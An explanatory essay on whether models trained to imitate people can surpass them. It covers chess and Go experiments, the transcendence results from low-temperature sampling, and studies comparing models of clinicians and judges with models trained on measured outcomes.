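Even a model that has learned to forecast better than people may not do so when it writes. Suppose a model predicts lab results better than any doctor. If a note breaks off at "Serum ammonia levels were found to be", the model's probabilities are its own best forecast of the result. If the note breaks off at "I expect that by tomorrow the patient will", the model should predict what the doctor writing it would expect, including her mistakes. The same model can therefore give a superhuman forecast in one sentence and a human one in the next. There is some evidence of similar hidden skill in models trained on human chess games.

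In the 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever suggested getting around this by asking the model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if nobody like that exists. He argued that a good enough model understands what makes people behave as they do, and could therefore extrapolate to such a person, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* similarly suggested prompting a model with the announcement of a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and letting it continue the text.

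The Stockfish heading would work because the model's training data includes real Stockfish games under such headings. The model has no correct proofs of the Riemann hypothesis to learn from, but many failed ones whose authors were sure they had succeeded. An accurate predictor might well continue the announcement with another failed proof. Sutskever's method therefore depends on how far a model can extrapolate, which the predictor argument doesn't establish.

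A model can predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it can first write out, step by step, how a person would reason about the story. Direct prediction can draw on patterns across millions of stories that no reader has noticed. Step-by-step reasoning borrows methods that people already know to work, and it may be better on many tasks. To the extent that a model's most useful abilities come from copying human reasoning, the argument for a human-level cap still has some force, even though the training text also records a great deal that no human decided.

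## Whether copying human choices holds a model to human skill

The human-level cap should hold best when people chose every training target and almost nothing in the data corrects their mistakes. Human chess games come close to this. A model trained to predict the next move learns from blunders as well as good moves, and the result of the game is the only hint that a move was a blunder. Chess skill can also be measured without relying on anyone's opinion, because players earn ratings by winning and losing. On the Elo scale, the best-known rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% of the points.

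### Why an average cannot beat its best member

Zhang and colleagues use the word transcendence for the case in which a model trained on experts' outputs performs better than the best of those experts. The proposition described earlier rules this out when the experts label the same inputs in equal shares and the model samples from exactly what it learned. Write $f_1, \dots, f_k$ for the experts, $\bar f$ for the average that the model learns, and $R$ for a predictor's average score, such as the share of best moves it finds. Then

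$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

If three players find the best move 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, a model that learns from all three equally and samples from what it learned finds it 40% of the time. It can tie with the best player only if all three are equally good. This limit holds for any group of experts, any way of scoring answers and any set of test questions, so more data doesn't remove it. But developers don't have to sample a model's answers at the probabilities it learned.

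### Favoring the most probable move

Sampling temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most probable output over the others. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Near 0, the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

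Suppose a chess position has seven legal moves, and every player in the training data plays the best one 40% of the time and each of the other six 10% of the time. A model that reproduces these frequencies also plays the best move 40% of the time when it samples at temperature 1. If it instead always plays its most probable move, it plays the best move every time, even though no player in the data did better than 40% and the model was never told which move was best.

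Now suppose the players still find the best move 40% of the time, but 45% of the time they make the same tempting error. The remaining 15% is spread over the five other moves. A model that samples moves in these proportions still scores 40%, but a model that always plays its most probable move makes the error every time and scores 0%.

| Temperature | Best move found when errors scatter | Best move found when one error is shared |
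|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 44% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, lowering the temperature modestly helps a little because it removes the rare errors before it starts to favor the common one. A low temperature favors the move that players choose most often, even when that move is a mistake.

Playing the most probable move can still beat the players overall when they share errors in some positions. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always giving the most probable answer does, with performance averaged over the whole test. If players' errors were scattered in 80% of positions and shared in the other 20%, the model playing its most probable move would find the best move 80% of the time, twice as often as any player. It would do worse than the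 players only if they shared an error in more than 60% of positions.

The vote can also be among one person's choices, since the first example equally describes a single player who knows the best move but picks at random 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model copying one such expert can surpass her at low temperature. Similarly, a statistical model of an expert judge can beat the judge because it leaves out her inconsistency.

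### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site. They trained separate 50-million-parameter models on games between players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, with no board, rules or player ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish, rated roughly 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

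They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though a later passage puts the first nearer 1450. The first model was therefore rated 450 to 500 points above the best player in its data. By the Elo formula, a gap of 450 points means an expected score of about 93%. The second model was rated about 200 points above the top rating in its data. At higher temperatures the models lost this advantage, as the theory predicts.

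The improvement came mainly from a small share of the moves. Compared with sampling at temperature 1, the lowest temperature raised the 1000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model agreed with Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23%. A model that usually disagrees with a strong engine but avoids the worst blunders fits the example in which errors scatter.

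The 1500 model did not beat the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was too uniform. They reason that a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. To check, they measured how widely players' choices spread over the legal moves in positions that came up more than 100 times. The spread was widest in the data capped at 1000 and narrowest in the data capped at 1500.

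This is modest support, since it rests on three datasets and leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. A network of this size that plays without seeing a board may also be unable to get much past 1500 whatever it trains on, and neither of the successful models got past that rating. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games would help separate the two explanations.

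Even the successes were at a rating far below that of strong human players. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are evidence of removing errors, not of finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

### Experts who know different things

A vote requires many people to have answered the same question, but much of what people write is about subjects they know better than most. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes three ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. One is the voting effect, which the paper calls skill denoising. The others are skill selection, in which the model learns each subject from the people who know it, and skill generalization, in which it combines knowledge that no one person has all of.

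The researchers tested each route on made-up facts about fictional people and places, which the models could not have encountered before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote paragraphs about these facts. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and had them complete sentences about the true facts.

In the skill denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other 80 scattered their wrong answers over many candidates. The model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, and close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1.

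A model can also exceed the experts' average through skill selection, because the proposition assumes that all experts label the same inputs in equal shares. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 50%. If they write equally often about both subjects, a model that samples from their average also scores 50%. But if each writes three quarters of the text on their own subject, the model scores 70% on both subjects, without lowering the temperature. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, this gain requires that, on average, whoever is better at a topic writes more about it.

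In one experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to what they knew. The researchers tested only experts who did this fairly strictly, and many people on the internet don't.

Skill selection gives a model breadth. In the example, even if the lawyer and the doctor answered questions only in their own subjects, the model would score 90% on both subjects. It would beat each of them on the whole test but only tie with the lawyer on law. Similarly, a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky with equal competence, which few people can, without knowing more than a specialist about any of them.

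Skill generalization comes closest to new knowledge. Suppose one expert knows which town a composer was born in and another knows which river runs through the town. Neither can name the river through the composer's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts, plus 80,000 combined facts whose two halves came from the same expert. They tested it on combinations whose halves came from different experts.

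The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts based on which names often appear together. Rephrasing the training paragraphs raised the score to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60%, though the researchers point out that this splits the question into two, each of which some expert could have answered. These scores are modest for a simple task, given that the model recalled the single facts almost perfectly.

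All three experiments use simulated experts whose errors and specialties follow rules the researchers chose. The experiments are good evidence that these conditions are enough for a model to surpass its sources, but they don't measure how often real text meets them. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model would learn something that isn't in anyone's data, even in pieces.

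Another approach is to estimate who is good at what and weight their examples accordingly. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without any ratings, using only a record of who made each choice. For demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$, their algorithm assumes

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

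where $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, and $\rho_i(s)$ is the demonstrator's expertise, from 0 to 1. An expertise of 1 means perfect play and 0 means choosing at random. The algorithm estimates everyone's expertise and the best policy together. On robot control, simple grid worlds and human chess endgames, it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. Beliaev and colleagues report that the learned policy can outperform even the best demonstrator, although the 21 wins are over other algorithms, not over people.

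This formula treats every mistake as random. It can't describe unskilled players who all make the same mistake, so the algorithm could rate that mistake as good play. Both this method and low temperature therefore work best when people make different mistakes.

### Skill that a weak setting hides

Maia-2 is a chess model that predicts which move a human player of a given rating would make. Its 11 rating settings run from below 1100 to 2000 and above. At a low setting, it is supposed to blunder like a beginner. A high setting avoids averaging over weaker players, but the model is still predicting what strong players do.

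Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked whether Maia-2 represents the position less accurately at low skill settings or has the information and doesn't use it. They collected more than a million positions in which it blundered at the lowest setting but chose a chess engine's top move at higher ones. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal numbers, for 172 chess concepts such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes were about 96% accurate at every setting, from beginner to expert.

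They next retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. This raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating band, below 1200, from 14.4% to 82.8%. Among the positions and settings where the original model had gone wrong, the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. An output layer trained only on internal states from the top rating setting still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the gain did not depend on training with states from beginner settings.

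This is good evidence that the beginner settings hold information that their moves don't reveal, which supports the idea that an imitator's output can understate its ability. The probes alone are weaker evidence. The pieces are in the same places at every setting, so it isn't very surprising that the model keeps track of a threatened bishop. The retrained layer did something more demanding by using that information to choose a better move.

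But the study doesn't show superhuman skill. The training labels were best moves that Maia-2 already found at its strongest human-level setting, and the researchers tested the new layers only on positions that met the same condition. On those positions, retraining could at most make the beginner settings play as well as the top one. In the highest reported rating band, 1800 to 1999, accuracy rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%.

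Jiao and colleagues retrained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, and a layer trained on one concept generally made the model worse than the original on positions that depended on another. To look for superhuman skill in Maia-2, researchers would need positions that its top setting gets wrong and a way to check whether its internal numbers still indicate the right move.

### Human moves against self-play in Go

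The clearest comparison between copying people and learning without them comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against copies of itself (DeepMind, 2017).

In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the researchers also trained a second network with the same design on expert moves from KGS, an online Go server. Both networks take a position and produce probabilities $p$ for each move and a prediction $v$ of who will win. Both learned by minimizing a loss of this form:

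$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $\pi$ is the target for the move. The middle term is the cross-entropy that imitation uses, and the last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. For the network trained on human games, $\pi$ is the move the expert played, and the researchers gave the first term less weight.

In self-play, $\pi$ comes from a search. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game could continue, using the current network to choose which continuations to explore and to judge how good they are. It then sets $\pi$ according to how often the search visited each move. The search usually picks stronger moves than the network would pick by itself, so the network is trained to copy play somewhat better than its own. As the network improves, the search and the targets improve too,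 whereas the experts' moves stay the same.

The human-trained network predicted 60.4% of expert moves on its KGS test set, a record at the time. It played better at first and was better at predicting who would win professional games. The self-trained network was worse at predicting human moves but overtook the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues conclude that the self-trained network may have been learning a strategy unlike human play. The result also shows that a network can predict human moves better than another and still play worse.

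After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee.

The two networks differ in more than who set their targets, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The self-play network trained on 4.9 million games, and the positions in them changed as it improved. Silver and colleagues don't report how the human-trained player would have done against the people whose games it learned from. They say only that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on performance. The experiment shows that self-play led to a much stronger player than imitation did with the same network design.

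Like the original AlphaGo, AlphaGo Master started from human games and became superhuman through self-play. It used the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, with some hand-designed features added. Master beat top professionals 60 games to 0 and reached a rating of 4,858. AlphaGo Zero then beat it by 89 games to 11. Starting from human games may have weakened Master, though the hand-designed features could also explain the difference.

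Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from searching during the game. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. Comparisons between AI systems and people can therefore depend heavily on whether the system is allowed to search.

### Networks that copy a chess engine

A network can also copy a program that already plays chess better than people. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion training examples. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move. To play, the network predicts this estimate for every legal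 move and picks the move with the highest one, without searching further.

The network trained on positions from 10 million human games, but its training targets did not come from people. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, far above what one would expect of the typical players in the training games. So training on ordinary players' positions did not hold the network to their level.

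The network was still weaker than Stockfish, the engine it was trained to copy. Against other programs on Lichess it rated 2299, while Stockfish rated 2713 with the time limit used for the training data. By the Elo formula, a player 414 points behind can expect to score about 8% of the available points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfectly copying the engine is not yet possible, and suggest that better designs or training methods might be needed, not just larger networks. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a paper on networks for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, points out that Ruoss and colleagues were trying to distill a search algorithm into a network, not to build the strongest possible player.

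Stockfish's evaluation is a program's output, so it counts as an observational record under the definition used so far. But it records what Stockfish computed, not who would have won with perfect play, so the cap rises to Stockfish's level, as with the Stockfish games on the internet discussed earlier.

Copies of an engine also struggle with positions unlike those in their training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of similar size on Stockfish's best moves. It matched the engine's first choice 56% of the time on ordinary test positions, but only 2% of the time on artificial boards with a few rooks and up to 15 knights, where 90% of its moves were still legal. Unlike Stockfish, the network can't work out an unfamiliar position by searching and has to rely on what it learned.

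Leela Chess Zero's network is trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero's, by copying a search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) tried to improve it through self-play without search, so that it would learn from the results of its own moves. The network started with a rating of 2374, and the best version gained about 17 points after 2,000 training steps. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. The researchers warn that even this small gain may be partly luck, because they picked the best of many versions.

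They also trained a copy of the network on chess puzzles with known solutions. This raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its rating in whole games by 258 points.

### How far each system rose above its sources

| System | Who or what set the targets | Strength of that source | Strength of the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' chess models | Players rated up to 1000 | 1000 at most | About 1450 to 1500 | About +450 to +500 |
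| | Players rated up to 1300 | 1300 at most | About 1500 | About +200 |
| | Players rated up to 1500 | 1500 at most | No better than the cap | None |
| Abreu and colleagues' fact model | 100 simulated experts | 20% correct | Over 80% correct | Over +60 percentage points |
| Maia-2 with a new output layer | Its own top setting | 100% on the selected positions | 83% to 91% | None |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | Stockfish, 50 ms per move | 2713 | 2299 | −414 |
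| Miłosz and colleagues' network | Its own games without search | 2374 at the start | About 2391 | About +17 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own search | No human source; AlphaGo Lee rated 3739 | 5185 | +1446 over AlphaGo Lee |

These ratings can be compared only within a row, because a rating depends on the opponents. The same network rated 2895 against people and 2299 against programs, so comparing 2895 with Stockfish's 2713 would wrongly suggest that the network was stronger than the program it learned from. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a list rating chess programs against each other put the current Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. Neither figure is on the Lichess scale.

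Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks that play without search because, they note, nobody has tested these networks in the kind of long games that decide human titles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives the only reported record outside online blitz, in which Leela's network won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

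Still, the chess and fact experiments refute the claim that a model trained only to copy people can never do better than the best of them. It can if people's errors scatter or their knowledge differs, and if either the developer doesn't simply sample at the learned probabilities or the experts write mostly about what they know. The mathematics doesn't restrict this to weak players. If the world's best players made scattered mistakes, a model that copied them at low temperature could play better than any of them. None of these experiments tried that, and stronger players' choices vary less, which is a reason to expect a smaller gain.

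A vote is also limited because it can only pick a move that many players already choose. AlphaGo Zero found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations they had not known. If no human player had ever tried a variation, a perfect copy of human play would give it a probability of zero, and changing the sampling temperature would leave it at zero.

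## Training on expert judgments against training on measured outcomes

Medical and legal records often contain both an expert's judgment and what happened afterwards. A defendant's file may hold his criminal record, the judge's decision to release him, and a note that he missed his court date. With such records, researchers can keep the inputs the same, change the training target from the judgment to the outcome, and see how much the model improves.

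### Statistical models of clinicians

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is an early comparison of this kind. Goldberg reanalyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Every patient had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, an older term for milder disorders such as anxiety. Goldberg measured each psychologist's accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect match.

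He then built a model of each psychologist with linear regression, which finds the 11 weights that make a weighted sum of the scores come as close as possible to that psychologist's ratings. The regression used no diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 models matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were fitted to. The average correlation with the diagnoses rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. The gain mostly held up on new patients. When Goldberg fitted the weights on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

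His explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or bored psychologist may rate a profile differently than she did last week, and this random variation can only make her less accurate. The regression always gives the same profile the same rating. The effect resembles averaging out one chess player's random errors.

But the regression also loses something, because a weighted sum can't express every judgment. A psychologist might find a high score on one scale alarming only when another score is low. Goldberg derived a formula for the net effect, where $\Delta$ is the model's accuracy minus the psychologist's:

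$$\Delta = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1 - R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1 - R_s^2}$$

Here $R_s$ measures how closely a weighted sum of the scores can reproduce the psychologist's ratings, and $R_e$ measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the diagnoses. $G$ is the correlation between those two sums, and $C$ is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. For the typical psychologist, $R_s$ was 0.77, $R_e$ was 0.46, $G$ was 0.68 and $C$ was 0.08. The model therefore gained about 0.07 in accuracy by being consistent and lost about 0.05 by leaving out the psychologist's valid insights that a weighted sum could not express.

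Training a model to copy experts therefore helps less when their judgments are already consistent. Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient and got a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical psychologist or the typical model of one psychologist. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33, since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

The best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. The best model reached 0.43, and it had learned only from the judgments of the third-best psychologist. But nobody could have picked out that model without knowing the diagnoses. Goldberg checked whether the best models came from the most consistent psychologists or from those who agreed most with the group, and neither trait reliably identified them.

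When he fitted the same kind of weighted sum directly to the diagnoses, the correlation was 0.46. That figure is slightly too high because he fitted and tested the weights on the same patients, but with only 11 weights and 861 patients, a standard correction lowers it only to about 0.45. Compared with the typical psychologist's correlation, the typical copy's was 0.03 higher and that of the regression on the diagnoses was about 0.17 higher. The typical psychologist's ratings explained 8% of the variation in the diagnoses, the typical copy 10%, and the regression about 20%.

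Copying an expert is meant for cases where nobody has recorded the outcome. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who rarely learns what happened to the people who called. If outcomes are available, he says, the expert should look for new clues and better ways to combine them, and leave the predicting to a formula. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* reviews later research that supports this. When the task is to predict a number, such as a student's graduate grades, from other numbers, formulas fitted to the outcome do better than expert intuition, and so do formulas that only simulate an expert.

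Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it, just as a chess model reproduces an error that most players make.

### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

In the psychologists' case, both models used the same 11 scores. A neural network that learns from images can also find features in them that no expert has thought to score, as a study of knee X-rays illustrates.

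Doctors rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears away the joint, by giving the X-ray a Kellgren–Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. Patients with the same grade can report very different amounts of pain, and in the United States Black patients report more pain than others with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

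In 2021 a team of computer scientists and economists tested these explanations by training a network to predict patients' knee pain from their X-rays. Pain was scored from 0 to 100, based on a questionnaire about how much the knee hurts during various activities. The network learned from 25,049 observations of 2,877 patients, and the researchers tested it on 1,295 others.

The model's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the radiologists' grades explained 10%. When the researchers used both to predict pain, the grades did not detectably improve accuracy.

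The network did more than subdivide the existing grades. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades, the groups matched the grades for only 49% of the knees. Nineteen features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, together explained 73% of the variation in the predictions. Accounting for these features did not weaken the relationship between the predictions and pain, so the network must have found something in the images that the radiologists had not recorded, though the researchers couldn't say what it was.

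Several results suggested that the network's predictions captured a real signal. Among patients who initially reported the same pain, those for whom the network predicted more pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits. The predictions also helped forecast whose grade would get worse. For the 22% of observations that came with an MRI scan, which shows soft tissue that X-rays miss, the network's reading of the X-ray explained 20% of the variation in pain, while the radiologists' scores of the scan explained 14%.

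On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Differences in the grade accounted for 9% of this gap, while differences in the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each group, which it couldn't have done just by recognizing a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. A good part of the extra pain therefore seems to have a physical cause that the grade doesn't measure.

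The network's advantage over the grade was smaller when the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set. The network then accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included Black patients.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades, and it reproduced the grades closely. They don't report how well this network predicted pain. A perfect copy of the grades would explain 10% of the variation in pain, as the grades do, though an imperfect one might explain slightly more by smoothing out the radiologists' inconsistencies.

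The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because the grade describes damage to the joint and they weren't asked to estimate how much the knee hurt. Radiologists who had spent years guessing patients' pain and then learning the answer might have noticed the signs the network detected. The study is good evidence that the grade leaves out information in the image, but weaker evidence that a person couldn't find it.

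Besides pain, the researchers trained the network to predict the 19 features that radiologists had recorded, to guide it toward medically meaningful features. These human judgments helped the network learn without limiting it to what radiologists could see, much as AlphaGo started by learning from human games.

### Judges and the defendants they release

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant won't return to court, so the decision depends on a prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions with a model's predictions, using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

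The judges released about 74% of defendants, and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict these failures from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees.

The model's ranking differed from the judges', especially for the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because they may have known that these defendants were risky but been reluctant to jail anyone, or they may have had information that the model lacked.

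The second possibility is hard to rule out because of the selective-labels problem. The data include whether a defendant came back to court only if a judge released him. Suppose that 20 of 100 young defendants have gang tattoos, which judges can see but which aren't in the records. If released, 60% of those with tattoos would fail to appear, compared with 10% of those without. The judges jail the 20 with tattoos and release the other 80, of whom 8 fail to appear. A model trained on these records would predict a 10% failure rate for all young defendants, so it would expect only 2 of the jailed 20 to fail to appear if released, when in fact 12 would. Anyone who used the model's own predictions to evaluate it would conclude that the judges had jailed 20 people unnecessarily.

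Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the model only to choose additional defendants to jail. Some judges are more lenient than others, but cases go largely to whichever judge is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 more of every 100 defendants, which lowered the number of failures to appear by 9.9%.

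The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the most lenient judges had jailed an extra 6.6 of every 100 people, choosing those with the highest predicted risk among the people they had released. Failures would have fallen by 20.1%. The researchers didn't have to guess anyone's behavior, because all of these people had gone free and the records showed whether they came back.

The calculation would still be misleading if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants from details outside the records, because the people they released would then have been safer than their files suggested. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people released by lenient judges and used it to predict failures among people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have had this skill.

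A model that makes all the decisions would also release some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers had to assume that each jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On this assumption, the model could have reduced failures by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed about 42% fewer people without more failures.

Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would have failed to appear, the reduction in failures was 58% as large, or roughly 14%. Most of the estimated gain did not depend on guesses about jailed defendants, because it came from jailing risky people whom the judges had released.

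### A copy of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also made Goldberg's comparison, training a second model on the same records to predict the judges' decisions. They again started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, but this time used the second model to choose whom else to jail, picking those whom judges would usually jail. Jailing another 6.6 of every 100 defendants this way reduced failures by 13.4%. The second model therefore did better than the judges it learned from, but worse than the model trained on what defendants did.

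| Task and measure | Experts | Model of the experts | Model trained on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis: correlation with the diagnosis (Goldberg, typical psychologist) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Bail: fall in failures to appear from the same extra jailing (Kleinberg and colleagues) | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Knee X-rays: share of the variation in pain explained | 10% | Not reported | 16% |

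The judges saw the defendant in person, while the copy had only the case file. If the judges had used what they saw well, the copy should have done worse than they did. It did better, and the researchers conclude that what the judges saw, or their mood, mostly added noise. The copy might also have done better because it pooled the opinions of many judges. To rule this out, the researchers trained copies of individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these also did better than the actual judges.

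Judges might also have aims that the model ignores. They may worry about violence, even though New York law tells them to consider only whether the defendant will come back. The model, trained on failures to appear, would still have reduced arrests for violent crimes by 15% among released defendants. It did not use defendants' race, and the researchers could adjust it to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges did, with almost no loss in performance. But they had no data on defendants' jobs or families, which some judges may consider.

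Later research on bail mostly supports the finding that judges make avoidable errors, but it also shows large differences between judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, so about one in ten may have known something useful that the algorithm didn't. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Evidence that judges make such mistakes as a group doesn't show that every judge does.

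Risk algorithms don't always outperform people. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk using more than 130 variables, is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Its formula is secret, so it is hard to say why. A defendant's file may contain only a little useful information, and untrained people may pick up most of it, which would already put them close to the best accuracy the file allows.

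### Outcomes that depend on people

The advantage of training on an outcome instead of a judgment depends on how directly the world determines the outcome. In Goldberg's study, the outcome was a diagnosis made by hospital staff. A model fitted to those diagnoses learns to predict what the staff decided, though they presumably knew much more about each patient than the 29 psychologists did.

Goldberg also marks only three of the seven patient groups as uncontaminated, which in this kind of research usually means that the people who made the diagnosis had not relied on the test being studied. If the hospital staff in the other four groups did look at the questionnaire, a model that predicts their diagnoses from it is partly learning how they read it. In the three uncontaminated groups, the typical model beat the typical psychologist in two but lost in the largest, where its correlation was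 0.13 and the psychologist's was 0.20. So the evidence that copying helps is weaker in the groups with the most trustworthy diagnoses.

In the knee study, the target was the patient's own report. Two people with the same damage may describe it differently, so the network learned something about how patients answer questionnaires as well as about their knees. This is less of a drawback here because treatment aims to relieve the pain patients feel.

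Court records show fairly directly whether a defendant missed a court date, but whether a defendant is arrested again also depends on the police. Suppose that 30% of the people in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime within a year. The police catch 20% of the offenders in one neighborhood and 40% in the other, where they patrol more. The records show new arrests for 6% of the first group and 12% of the second. A model trained on these records would rate people in the second neighborhood as twice as dangerous, although both groups offend at the same rate, and more data of the same kind would reinforce the error. The model could predict arrests better than any judge and still predict crime worse than a fair-minded judge would.

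*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* proposes forecasting reoffending from the Police National Computer, the United Kingdom's central criminal records database. People enter the database when they receive a disposition, the formal result of a criminal case. The forecast target is therefore further contact with the justice system, which leaves out crimes that nobody reports or solves.

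Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) note in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that selective labels can also make it difficult to find out whether such a model is biased. To tell whether a bail algorithm treats Black and white defendants alike when their true risk is the same, one has to know the true risk of people whom judges never released.

The choice of outcome matters even when every record is accurate. When Kleinberg and colleagues ranked defendants by their risk of failing to appear, arrests for murder, rape and robbery fell by 13% with no change in the number of people in jail. When they trained the model on those crimes instead, those arrests fell by 57%. Both models learned from recorded events in the same files, but a person had to decide which event was most important to predict.

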